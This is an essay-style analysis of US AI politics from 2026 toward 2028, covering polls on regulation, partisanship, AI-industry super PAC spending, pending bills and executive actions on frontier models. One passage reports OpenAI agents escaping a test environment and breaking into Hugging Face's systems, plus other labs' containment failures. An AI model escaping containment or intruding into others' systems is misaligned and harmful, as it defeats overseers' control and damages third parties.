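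Labor's quick success is the most encouraging case for advocates who want fast results, but it came when Democrats held more than two thirds of both chambers. In January 2027 they will have about 60% of the House and 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, with a Republican in the White House. Labor could also offer the party millions of members. Leicht notes that the Christian right likewise brings voters in states that Republicans need, which the tech right can't do. Safety advocates can't do this either, and they have fewer powerful allies than the tech right. They can offer expertise and some money, which a party can replace more easily than votes.

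Groups without voters do better on issues that few people follow. Leicht's example is cryptocurrency, where hardly anyone outside the industry cared enough to object to its demands. More people now follow AI, so a politician who does a favor for an AI group has to consider who will be angry.

The cross-party penalty varied even more than the gain. Climate advocates lost much of a 29-year project in one vote, while the NRA won one of its most valuable laws with help from the party it usually opposed. If an AI group could lean toward one party with a similarly small penalty, say 0.1 instead of 0.3 in the earlier model, that party would need only a 33% chance of governing to make the alliance worthwhile, instead of 60%. But the NRA did this when many Democrats represented rural, conservative districts. Far fewer politicians in either party now represent districts that lean toward the other.

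AI's opponents and supporters have not yet divided by party as those of climate policy have. Both parties contain people who want strict rules and people who want few. Leicht argues that the split among Republicans sometimes lets outsiders use one faction to stop the other. They could do this vote by vote without joining anyone. But the reviewer's explanation of the climate split could easily apply to AI too. Safety rules that seriously threaten AI companies' income will give those companies a reason to seek a party's protection, and their opponents may then end up in the other party without having chosen it.

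AI policy groups may also have a quicker option than becoming an anchor, which is to win over a group that already is one. Schlozman observes that anchoring groups control which newcomers a party lets in. Unions influence what Democrats will accept on AI and jobs, and religious conservatives influence what Republicans will accept on AI and children. An AI group that wins over one of them gets the benefit of an alliance that took decades to build. In return, it must support its partner's priorities. Neither unions nor churches have given much thought to whether an AI company should test its models for dangerous behavior before using them to build the next ones.

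## Is AI becoming a partisan issue, and can advocates work with both parties?

An advocate can stay neutral only while both parties are open to persuasion. If AI becomes as partisan as climate policy did, each party will have its own position and experts, and a neutral group will have little to offer either.

### What voters want

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, though the size of those majorities depends a good deal on the question and on who asks it.

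*Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports on an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters about stricter government regulation of AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) gives the results of a progressive polling project that asked Americans that same week whether they wanted more or less regulation. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) describes a June report from the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safeguards. *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (Fox News) includes a May Fox News poll that made voters choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (Axios, 2026) covers a university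 poll from March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the government had done too much or too little.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Wants stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Supports regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
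| Fox News, May | Puts the public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Vanderbilt, March | Favors regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Thinks the government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |

The widest gap is in the Annenberg poll, the only one here that asked people to judge what the government had done under Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters that doesn't name its sponsor, shows the same effect more clearly. In it, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but only 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 40% of Republicans. Another 42% of Republicans weren't sure.

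Voters also divide more by party over some AI issues than over regulation in general. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centres, according to the Taiwanese report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026). In June, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told the same pollsters that they worried about AI taking a job in their household, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

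Researchers who have looked for a party divide mostly find a weak one. A survey report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded that AI is "not a polarized issue", although the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that party had no significant effect on views about regulating AI once researchers accounted for race, education, income, ideology and age. This result is less striking than it sounds, because controlling for ideology removes much of what separates the parties. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found the two parties equally worried about AI but still divided over regulation.

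### How much voters care

Broad support for regulation gives politicians little reason to act if nobody bases their vote on it. Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue that year. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

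Choosing AI as one of five priorities is easy, but when pollsters allowed only one answer before the midterms, almost no one chose it. Other surveys can't identify voters who put AI first. In August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults to name the country's most important problem, but AI wasn't among the 14 answers offered. Seven percent chose "Other," and some people worried about AI may have chosen the economy instead.

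Poll questions about future elections probably overstate how much voters care about AI. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and jobs, but few people would tell a pollster that a candidate doesn't need a plan.

### Which party voters trust

Neither party has a settled advantage on AI. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), voters preferred the Democrats on the issue by 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave the Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant lead for the Democrats.

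Such contradictory results suggest that many people are answering a question they haven't thought about. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), also from September, supports this. Democrats led on AI by 42% to 29%, but the remaining 29% of registered voters saw no difference between the parties or gave no opinion, a larger share than on any of the six other issues in the poll. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI.

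Opinion on AI splits along party lines when a poll question names a politician. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, from The Brighter Side of News, covers a poll that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. She would have, according to 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap is only about ten points smaller than the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy.

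### Votes and bills in Congress

Politicians have been less united on AI than voters, though their best-known vote on it was almost unanimous. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. No Democrat voted for the bill. In the Senate, the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the ban, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

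Advocates shouldn't count all 99 senators who voted to remove the ban as potential allies, because they had different reasons for doing so. Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate's version of the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn fell through and he could see that he would lose. Blackburn wanted to protect laws such as Tennessee's, which guards musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Others objected to Congress overriding the states on anything. Some of these senators might well vote against a federal law that required safety tests.

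The parties have worked together on narrower subjects. The Take It Down Act, which Cruz wrote with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI. It passed the House 409 to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it the next month. Some members have also crossed party lines on frontier AI. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal evaluation. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte led a 2024 task force on AI with 12 members from each party. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the draft bill of June 2026, which would set federal rules for frontier developers.

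A bill with one sponsor from each party shows only that two members agree. Knowing what the parties think would require recorded votes on frontier safety, and Congress has held almost none.

There is some sign of a partisan split among the 2026 candidates. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) lists four congressional candidates who could strengthen the bloc for AI safeguards, all Democrats. One of them, Abdul El-Sayed, ran for the Senate in Michigan proposing a new federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. Curi also describes a Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, that ran ads attacking Republicans' records on AI, although the Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, targeted members of both parties. Republicans who want safeguards have had more success at the state level. Doug Fiefia of Utah, for example, won his primary in June (Axios, *AI money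 finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

### Will AI be partisan by 2028?

Some safety advocates expect AI to become partisan by 2028 whatever they do. When few people choose candidates based on an issue, politicians lose nothing by working with the other party on it. Once many people do, each party wants a position that sets it apart, and primary candidates compete to hold that position most firmly. The United States has only two major parties, so an issue that matters to voters is hard to keep nonpartisan. The presidential primaries would give both parties an occasion to choose sides.

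Some political science research suggests that an issue can become partisan when political leaders take it up. In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties split more when the president took up an issue, even one with no obvious ideological side. Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters more often adopt the policies of politicians they already like than choose politicians for their policies. Many of the Republicans and Democrats who now give pollsters similar answers about AI may start to give different ones if the 2028 nominees disagree about it.

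When an issue becomes popular, the people who take it up also care about different things from the specialists who worked on it before. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, writes that most people who now regulate AI, protest against it or argue about it are interested in how it affects their existing beliefs and agendas. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, similarly expects AI's unpopularity to depend less on how dangerous it is than on whether politicians find it a useful way to talk about economic and cultural grievances, which are already associated with particular parties.

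If AI divides the parties, Democrats are more likely to become the party that opposes it. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans are less likely to turn against AI over jobs than Democrats are, and less likely than most people assume. Republicans also have to defend the record of a president from their own party, and Ortutay and Sanders found that 67% of adults disapprove of how he has handled AI.

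However, the working paper *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* suggests that AI may not polarize people as past economic shocks did, because its effects are so uncertain. The study tested competing political messages about AI and automation in several countries. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but people who saw them became less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. AI may become more polarizing once voters know someone who lost a job to it.

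AI could also divide each party. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the debate is better understood as one between populists and defenders of institutions. Republicans have been the more populist party since 2016, but Trump's order against state AI laws favored wealthy companies over the consumer protections that populists want. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have both called for federal action on AI. A presidential nominee could settle the dispute within either party, but trade has been a prominent issue for decades and still divides both.

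The events of 2026 partly test the theory. AI's salience tripled in ten months, while support for more regulation rose six points to 66%, and a majority of Republicans still favored it. If attention alone split the parties, some of the split should have been visible by October. But the theory depends mostly on leaders, and no presidential candidate was yet campaigning on AI.

Trump's record and data centres therefore seem likely to be partisan issues by 2028, since the gaps between the parties are already wide. This is much less certain for rules such as testing before release. Advocates can't stop a nominee from adopting AI as a cause, but they can affect whether a particular safeguard has supporters in both parties when that happens, so the claim that they can't affect the outcome is too strong.

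If AI becomes partisan, a neutral advocate can influence fewer of the other party's decisions, so the cross-party penalty in the model shrinks. Suppose the penalty halves from 0.3 to 0.15 after January 2029, and the gain stays at 0.2. An alliance would then break even at a 43% chance that the allied party governs, instead of 60%. Under Greenblatt's weights, the period after January 2029 would add about 0.04 to the value of an alliance with the Democrats, instead of subtracting about 0.02.

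That seems to favor joining the Democrats early, but an advocate who expects AI to become partisan still has good reason to wait until it does. Trump's administration makes most decisions until January 2029, and if it makes four fifths of them, offending it subtracts another 0.033. The total is then about +0.006 even if a partisan split is certain, and negative if it isn't.

### Quiet, attention or a deal

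Advocates who expect AI to become partisan have suggested three ways to prepare for it.

Advocates could try to keep the issue quiet and pass what they can while few people are watching. A group that doesn't need popular support for its proposal has reason to avoid getting the public involved. In 2021, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias coined the term "Secret Congress" for the many bipartisan laws that pass because neither party's voters notice them. Leicht made a related case in the September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warning in the subtitle that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control".

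But advocates don't control how much attention AI gets. Layoffs, electricity bills and rogue agents made news in 2026 without their help. Low public attention also favors whichever side has the most lobbyists, which on AI is the industry.

Another approach is to use public attention to get safeguards adopted while politicians want to be seen doing something. But the public may want something else. Stan reports that in November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes may slow the building of computing capacity in some places, but they don't require anyone to test a model. An advocate who supports such a campaign also inherits its opponents, including construction unions and the towns that want the tax revenue.

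The remaining approach is to offer the industry a compromise while populists threaten it with something worse. Under Leicht's proposed deal on preemption, for example, the industry would get one federal rulebook in return for real safeguards. Safety advocates can point out that a later Congress under more public pressure might offer much worse terms. That threat became more believable after the midterms. The approach needs votes from both parties, so a group can pursue it without joining either.

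The deal's weak point is that safety advocates can't stop populists from campaigning against AI companies. A company that accepts the deal may still face a campaign against data centres the following year, so it will offer less. The deal also has to pass before the primaries make compromise embarrassing. Even so, it depends less on luck than the other two options, because advocates can use public attention without having to create or control it.

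### How donors fund both parties

The AI industry has tried to keep allies in both parties through political spending. It copied this method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC network, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024 to defeat critics and reward allies among both Democrats and Republicans.

| Network | What it wants | Main funders | Democratic arm | Republican arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
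| Fairshake | Favorable rules for cryptocurrency | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz | Protect Progress | Defend American Jobs |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Think Big | American Mission |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values PAC |

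The separate arms let the same donors use different language with each party. American Mission, whose network also had an arm for electing Democrats, ran an ad telling Texas Republicans that the congressional candidate Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". The ad cost about $372,000 to air and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but not AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Curi found that both AI networks' ads largely avoided the topic of AI.

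Leading the Future's staff also come from both parties. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* identifies its leaders as Zac Moffatt, who co-founded a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, who used to work for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and is also a spokesman for Fairshake. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, sends candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. The nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed points out.

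The network splits some of its money evenly between the parties, but its policy is less balanced. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that it gave $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2025) reported at the network's launch that it would back candidates from both parties but follow David Sacks's approach to regulation. A Democrat who took its help was therefore expected to move toward a position held in Trump's White House.

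Leading the Future has announced larger totals than its election filings show. It said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the filings. Pledges and money for the nonprofit may explain some of the difference. Announcing a large total can itself help the group, since a politician who fears a $125 million campaign may back down before anyone spends the money.

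Public First is also built around a nonprofit, Public First Action, with a super PAC for each party and a third that supports both. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in early 2026. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given it millions on the condition that none of the money goes to elections, and that Amodei personally gave the super PAC network $1 million.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future began well. In March, all three House candidates it backed in Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina won, each with at least $500,000 of its support (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)). All three seats were safely Republican, so the primaries mattered more than the general election.

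Its largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and lost. Leading the Future defeated its target, but the winner was another Democrat who wanted AI safeguards. The group may still have frightened other legislators, which was probably one of its aims. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. Fortune itself judged, after 35 elections, that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

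The networks then became more careful. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, according to Stan. Public First blamed the industry's agenda for the losses, but Republicans backed by pro-safety money lost too.

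Fairshake spent far more and has the most complete record. After the election, it told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) grouped the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

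The 92% figure therefore mostly measures how many safe races Fairshake chose to enter. Someone who picked the winners of 18 races by tossing a coin would get at least ten right about 41% of the time. The record shows no sign that the money had an effect, though some of those candidates might have lost without it.

Fairshake did better in primaries than in November. It lost three out of four competitive general elections. Its largest loss was in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, two years after claiming credit for removing him. Its one win was in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent running against a Republican senator.

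### What this means for working with both parties

In all four of those races, Fairshake's money helped the Republican. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race also supported a Republican. Both networks gave to candidates from both parties, but mostly in uncompetitive races. In the general elections that could affect control of Congress, they backed the Republican side, which lost. These defeats are weak evidence against two-party strategies because the networks weren't following one in the races that mattered most.

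In such a bad year for Republicans, many of the same candidates would have lost even if AI and crypto groups had spent nothing. The AI networks were also fairly small, spending $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while Elon Musk alone contributed more than $400 million to the midterms, by Curi's account.

The results show that donors who fund both parties can still make enemies by attacking individual politicians. Brown will vote on crypto legislation after the industry spent two elections trying to keep him out of the Senate. Juliana Stratton of Illinois joins him there, and by White's count the industry spent $10.3 million trying to defeat her in the Democratic primary. An advocacy group that only briefs legislators and drafts bills avoids this risk, but it also can't threaten to spend against them.

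Election results can't show whether the money changed what politicians do. A donor who gives to both parties to move their positions, as in Grossman and Helpman's model, can succeed even if many of the candidates it backs lose. White thinks that much of crypto's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its money, which the losses have reduced. A vote in Congress on frontier AI in 2027 would be a better test, because the Democrats and Republicans whom Leading the Future supported would have to choose between its position and that of most voters in both parties.

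## What can be done before the 2028 election, and what depends on the next president?

The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, a little over 25 months away. Until then, advocates can try to influence a Democratic Congress, a Republican administration and the people competing to replace Trump. These groups will be most open to persuasion at different times, so advocates need to plan when to approach each one.

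### A short window for legislation

At the start of 2026, Leicht predicted that Congress would be deadlocked until the midterms and then have a short window in which it could pass a substantial AI law. The window would close around late 2027, when the presidential primary campaigns began, and no such law would pass during the primaries. He thought the main obstacle was that too many lawmakers were content to wait. But he expected that after the midterms, few would want to tell voters they had done nothing about a technology everyone was discussing.

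Most of this has held up so far. Congress passed no major AI law before the midterms, and Alex Bores lost his New York primary, as Leicht had thought likely. He expected little else to happen in AI policy before November, but the administration then restricted the release of a frontier model. He also assumed majorities would stay thin enough for a few ambitious lawmakers to block a deal. House Democrats now have at least 259 seats, so they can lose 41 of their own votes and still have the 218 needed to pass a bill.

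Leicht doubted that a law passed in this window would be good, since the desire to pass something would shape it more than any particular proposal would. He advised safety advocates to tie their ideas to problems voters already care about, because negotiators will drop a clever frontier provision as soon as it gets in the way of something more popular. On child safety, for example, advocates could argue for testing models for deception and sycophancy instead of checking users' ages. The same tests would also help with more capable systems.

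### The bills

Democrats plan several bills on AI and data centres. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to become Senate majority leader, wants to protect consumers from higher electricity costs caused by data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan plans to require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. She will also pursue a bill clarifying that companies can be liable when their AI systems cause harm. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio wants a single "mega" bill covering data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, Broadband Breakfast reports.

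Democrats in Congress are split between members who want to compromise with Republicans on AI and members who want sweeping rules, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. An opinion article from Rep. Liccardo's office argues that slowing innovation would let China write the rules, and that Democrats should use the building boom to train workers and deal with utility bills.

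The most detailed bipartisan text is the draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June, which Leicht describes in *The Flood* as nearly 300 pages long. It would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and strengthen and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, the industry would get its three-year ban on state laws about AI development.

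Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran ads against Trahan that attacked preemption and didn't discuss what the draft would do for safety. Leicht attributes the rejection to two decisions. The groups held out for a better deal, which they believed rising public concern would bring, and they had allied with unions, child safety groups and populists who would never trade state laws for narrow rules on frontier models. He considers both decisions reasonable but thinks other lawmakers learned from the campaign that safety advocates could run attack ads against them for proposing a compromise on safety.

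The groups were right that the next Congress would be friendlier, but they will face the same choice again in 2027, and the next chance after that may not come until a new president has settled in. Suppose they can get a law that starts in January 2028 or wait for one that starts in January 2030. If both laws last and are equally likely to pass, the sets of importance weights given earlier show how much better the later law has to be to be worth waiting for.

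| Weights on the present term, the next and later years | Share of decisions a 2028 law covers | Share a 2030 law covers | How good the later law must be, relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's: 15%, 25%, 60% | 93% | 79% | 1.17 times |
| Greenblatt's, adjusted for leverage: 44%, 24%, 32% | 78% | 50% | 1.56 times |
| Short timeline: 80%, 15%, 5% | 60% | 16% | 3.69 times |

Holding out for a moderately better law makes sense for advocates who think the decisive years are far off. Those who expect them soon should accept a fairly disappointing compromise in 2027, even one that gives up some state laws for three years.

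### The votes

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, assuming that no Democrat defects. That is about one in six of the Republicans in the House and one in four in the Senate. (A recount and two runoffs could still reduce the House figure to 28.)

A bill that Trump accepts needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate, and no House Republicans. Overriding his veto would take seven more Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. Trump could also let a bill become law without endorsing it, because a bill becomes law if the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

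Congress rarely overrides vetoes. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode only one of those vetoes, on the defense bill that contained the National AI Initiative Act. The House voted 322 to 87 to override, and the Senate voted 81 to 13. Both parties wanted to fund the military, and Trump had less than three weeks left in office.

The annual defense bill is a good place for AI rules because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to insert AI rules into bills of this kind. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so the one due in late 2027 could still include an AI provision after the primary campaign has made a separate AI law too difficult to pass.

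But legislators can also easily keep unwanted additions out of a must-pass bill. Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the defense bill in late 2025 and failed. Leicht concluded that a single influential legislator can block such an attempt, and that each last-minute attempt uses up goodwill. Democratic committee chairs will now be able to keep preemption out, but Republicans whose votes are needed to pass the bill may be able to keep out mandatory testing.

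### Is a deal likely?

Reuters gave any AI legislation "steep odds" while Trump is president because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, also expects stiff opposition from the administration. Mills, however, said a law is much more likely than people think, partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Londono thinks the president's veto power creates an opportunity for a light-touch law because it gives Democrats a reason to moderate their demands.

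Leicht expected Trump to sign a bill that passed Congress, since vetoing a rare bipartisan agreement would embarrass Vance as he ran for president. That reasoning is weaker now that some of Vance's allies doubt any Republican can win in 2028. It also applies only to a bill with broad support in both parties. If a bill passed with every Democrat and four Republican senators, a veto would probably please more Republican primary voters than it upset.

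The terms may be a bigger problem than the number of votes. Preempting state AI laws is the obvious thing to offer Trump, who tried to do it by executive order, but many Democrats and most of the safety groups' allies oppose it. A strong testing bill without preemption would unite more Democrats but give Trump little reason to accept it. A narrower trade, such as reporting rules and money for government testing in exchange for a temporary limit on state laws, looks more likely than either. An AI disaster could change this within weeks.

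Democrats can investigate companies without Trump's consent because committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools took unintended actions. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress and to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Breaking a voluntary commitment may therefore cause trouble for a company even if nobody can enforce the commitment.

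### What the administration did in 2026

While Congress waited, the administration went through several AI policies in five months. Anthropic had first given only selected users access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed security officials. It later released Fable for general use, a version with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

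Trump was due to sign an order on such models on May 21 but put it off. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and other technology leaders. He signed a scaled-back order on June 2. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the period for voluntary government review had fallen from 90 days to 30.

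*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches.

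Ten days later, the Commerce Department went much further and told Anthropic, in a secret letter dated June 12, to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department used an existing power to require an export license by notifying one company. Nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. According to Just Security, the power had not been used so broadly before. Anthropic couldn't apply the ban only to foreigners, some of whom worked for the company, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

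The administration said it feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. An official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said the episode had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government then let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos and relaxed the controls on Fable on June 30. By then, Anthropic had promised to give federal authorities early access to future models and to assign research teams to the government's concerns.

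Worse incidents followed. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures that summer. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but still hadn't published it by September 10 (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier AI companies had also stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

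On September 29, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). At the announcement, Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

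### Did events matter more than allies?

The tech right was allied with Trump throughout 2025, and the administration placed no controls on frontier models that year. The administration acted in 2026 because the models had changed. The alliance didn't prevent the June 12 letter, which many technology investors disliked.

Between May 21 and June 2, by contrast, the order became weaker even though the models hadn't changed. If the reports about the phone calls are right, a few people with access to Trump cut the review period by two thirds in those 12 days. The months after the Hugging Face breach also suggest that incidents alone don't produce strong rules. The timing of the administration's actions seems to have depended on events, while its allies had a large say in the policy's content.

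This is some evidence that an alliance helps, though only those who already have one. Sacks had worked for Trump and raised money for him. No safety group had comparable access, and a group that began supporting Trump late was unlikely to get it. Most groups could more easily have prepared for the event itself than gained that access. When officials suddenly need a testing plan, they have little time to write one, and they may use a good draft from a group they don't particularly like.

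### The case for the 2028 primaries

The events of June also showed how much a president can do to an AI company without Congress. This power is central to Herd's argument in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026) that advocates should help elect a president from either party who sincerely worries about AI. Such a president could slow development and force companies to take safety measures, and many careful forecasts have transformative AI arriving during the 2029 to 2033 term.

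Because the public already dislikes AI, Herd expects both nominees to sound cautious by the general election, whatever they believe. He focuses on the primaries because they are voters' only chance to choose a sincere candidate, and neither party will have a sitting president on the ballot. Advocates so have until the end of 2027 to find suitable candidates or persuade the likely ones. He suggests giving extra attention to conservatives, since Democrats are more likely to adopt the cause first and make it partisan.

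In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further, predicting that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election. He cites estimates that the capabilities of the best models double about every four months. At that rate, eight doublings would make them around 250 times as capable by the election as they were in early 2026. He expects voters to feel the effects personally through job losses, hacking, government surveillance and new weapons. He also warns that the longer politicians wait, the more likely they are to respond to a crisis with a hasty law that protects people poorly and still damages the industry.

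McGuire's forecast would require a lot to change in two years. Models improved enormously in 2026, but voters still ranked AI far below the cost of living. Even if capabilities double eight times, public concern may not grow as much, especially if employment holds up. But Herd's plan doesn't require AI to be the top issue. When a commenter cited a poll in which only 7% of voters named immigration as their top concern, he replied that AI could reach a similar level and that this would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. He thinks candidates' beliefs tend to follow, because people come to believe what they keep saying and what they hear from their staff.

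### Objections to waiting for a new president

The same commenter doubted that AI would decide many primary votes, and compared AI safety advocates to the many other groups that consider their own issue a threat to civilization and that successful politicians learn to ignore. The commenter recommended pointing to harms that have already happened, such as biased hiring systems, and proposing practical remedies. Herd conceded that he was arguing only that AI might become important enough to affect the race, and that advocates should prepare in case it does.

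Another commenter asked which serious candidates worry about catastrophic risk, and a third went through the possible candidates. Ossoff has pressed for mandatory screening of DNA orders, to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a stronger bill. Ocasio-Cortez supports a moratorium on data centres that would greatly slow the industry, but describes AI as a bubble. Vance has read *AI 2027* and takes the technology seriously, though he has tended to dismiss safety concerns. Rubio has said almost nothing about it.

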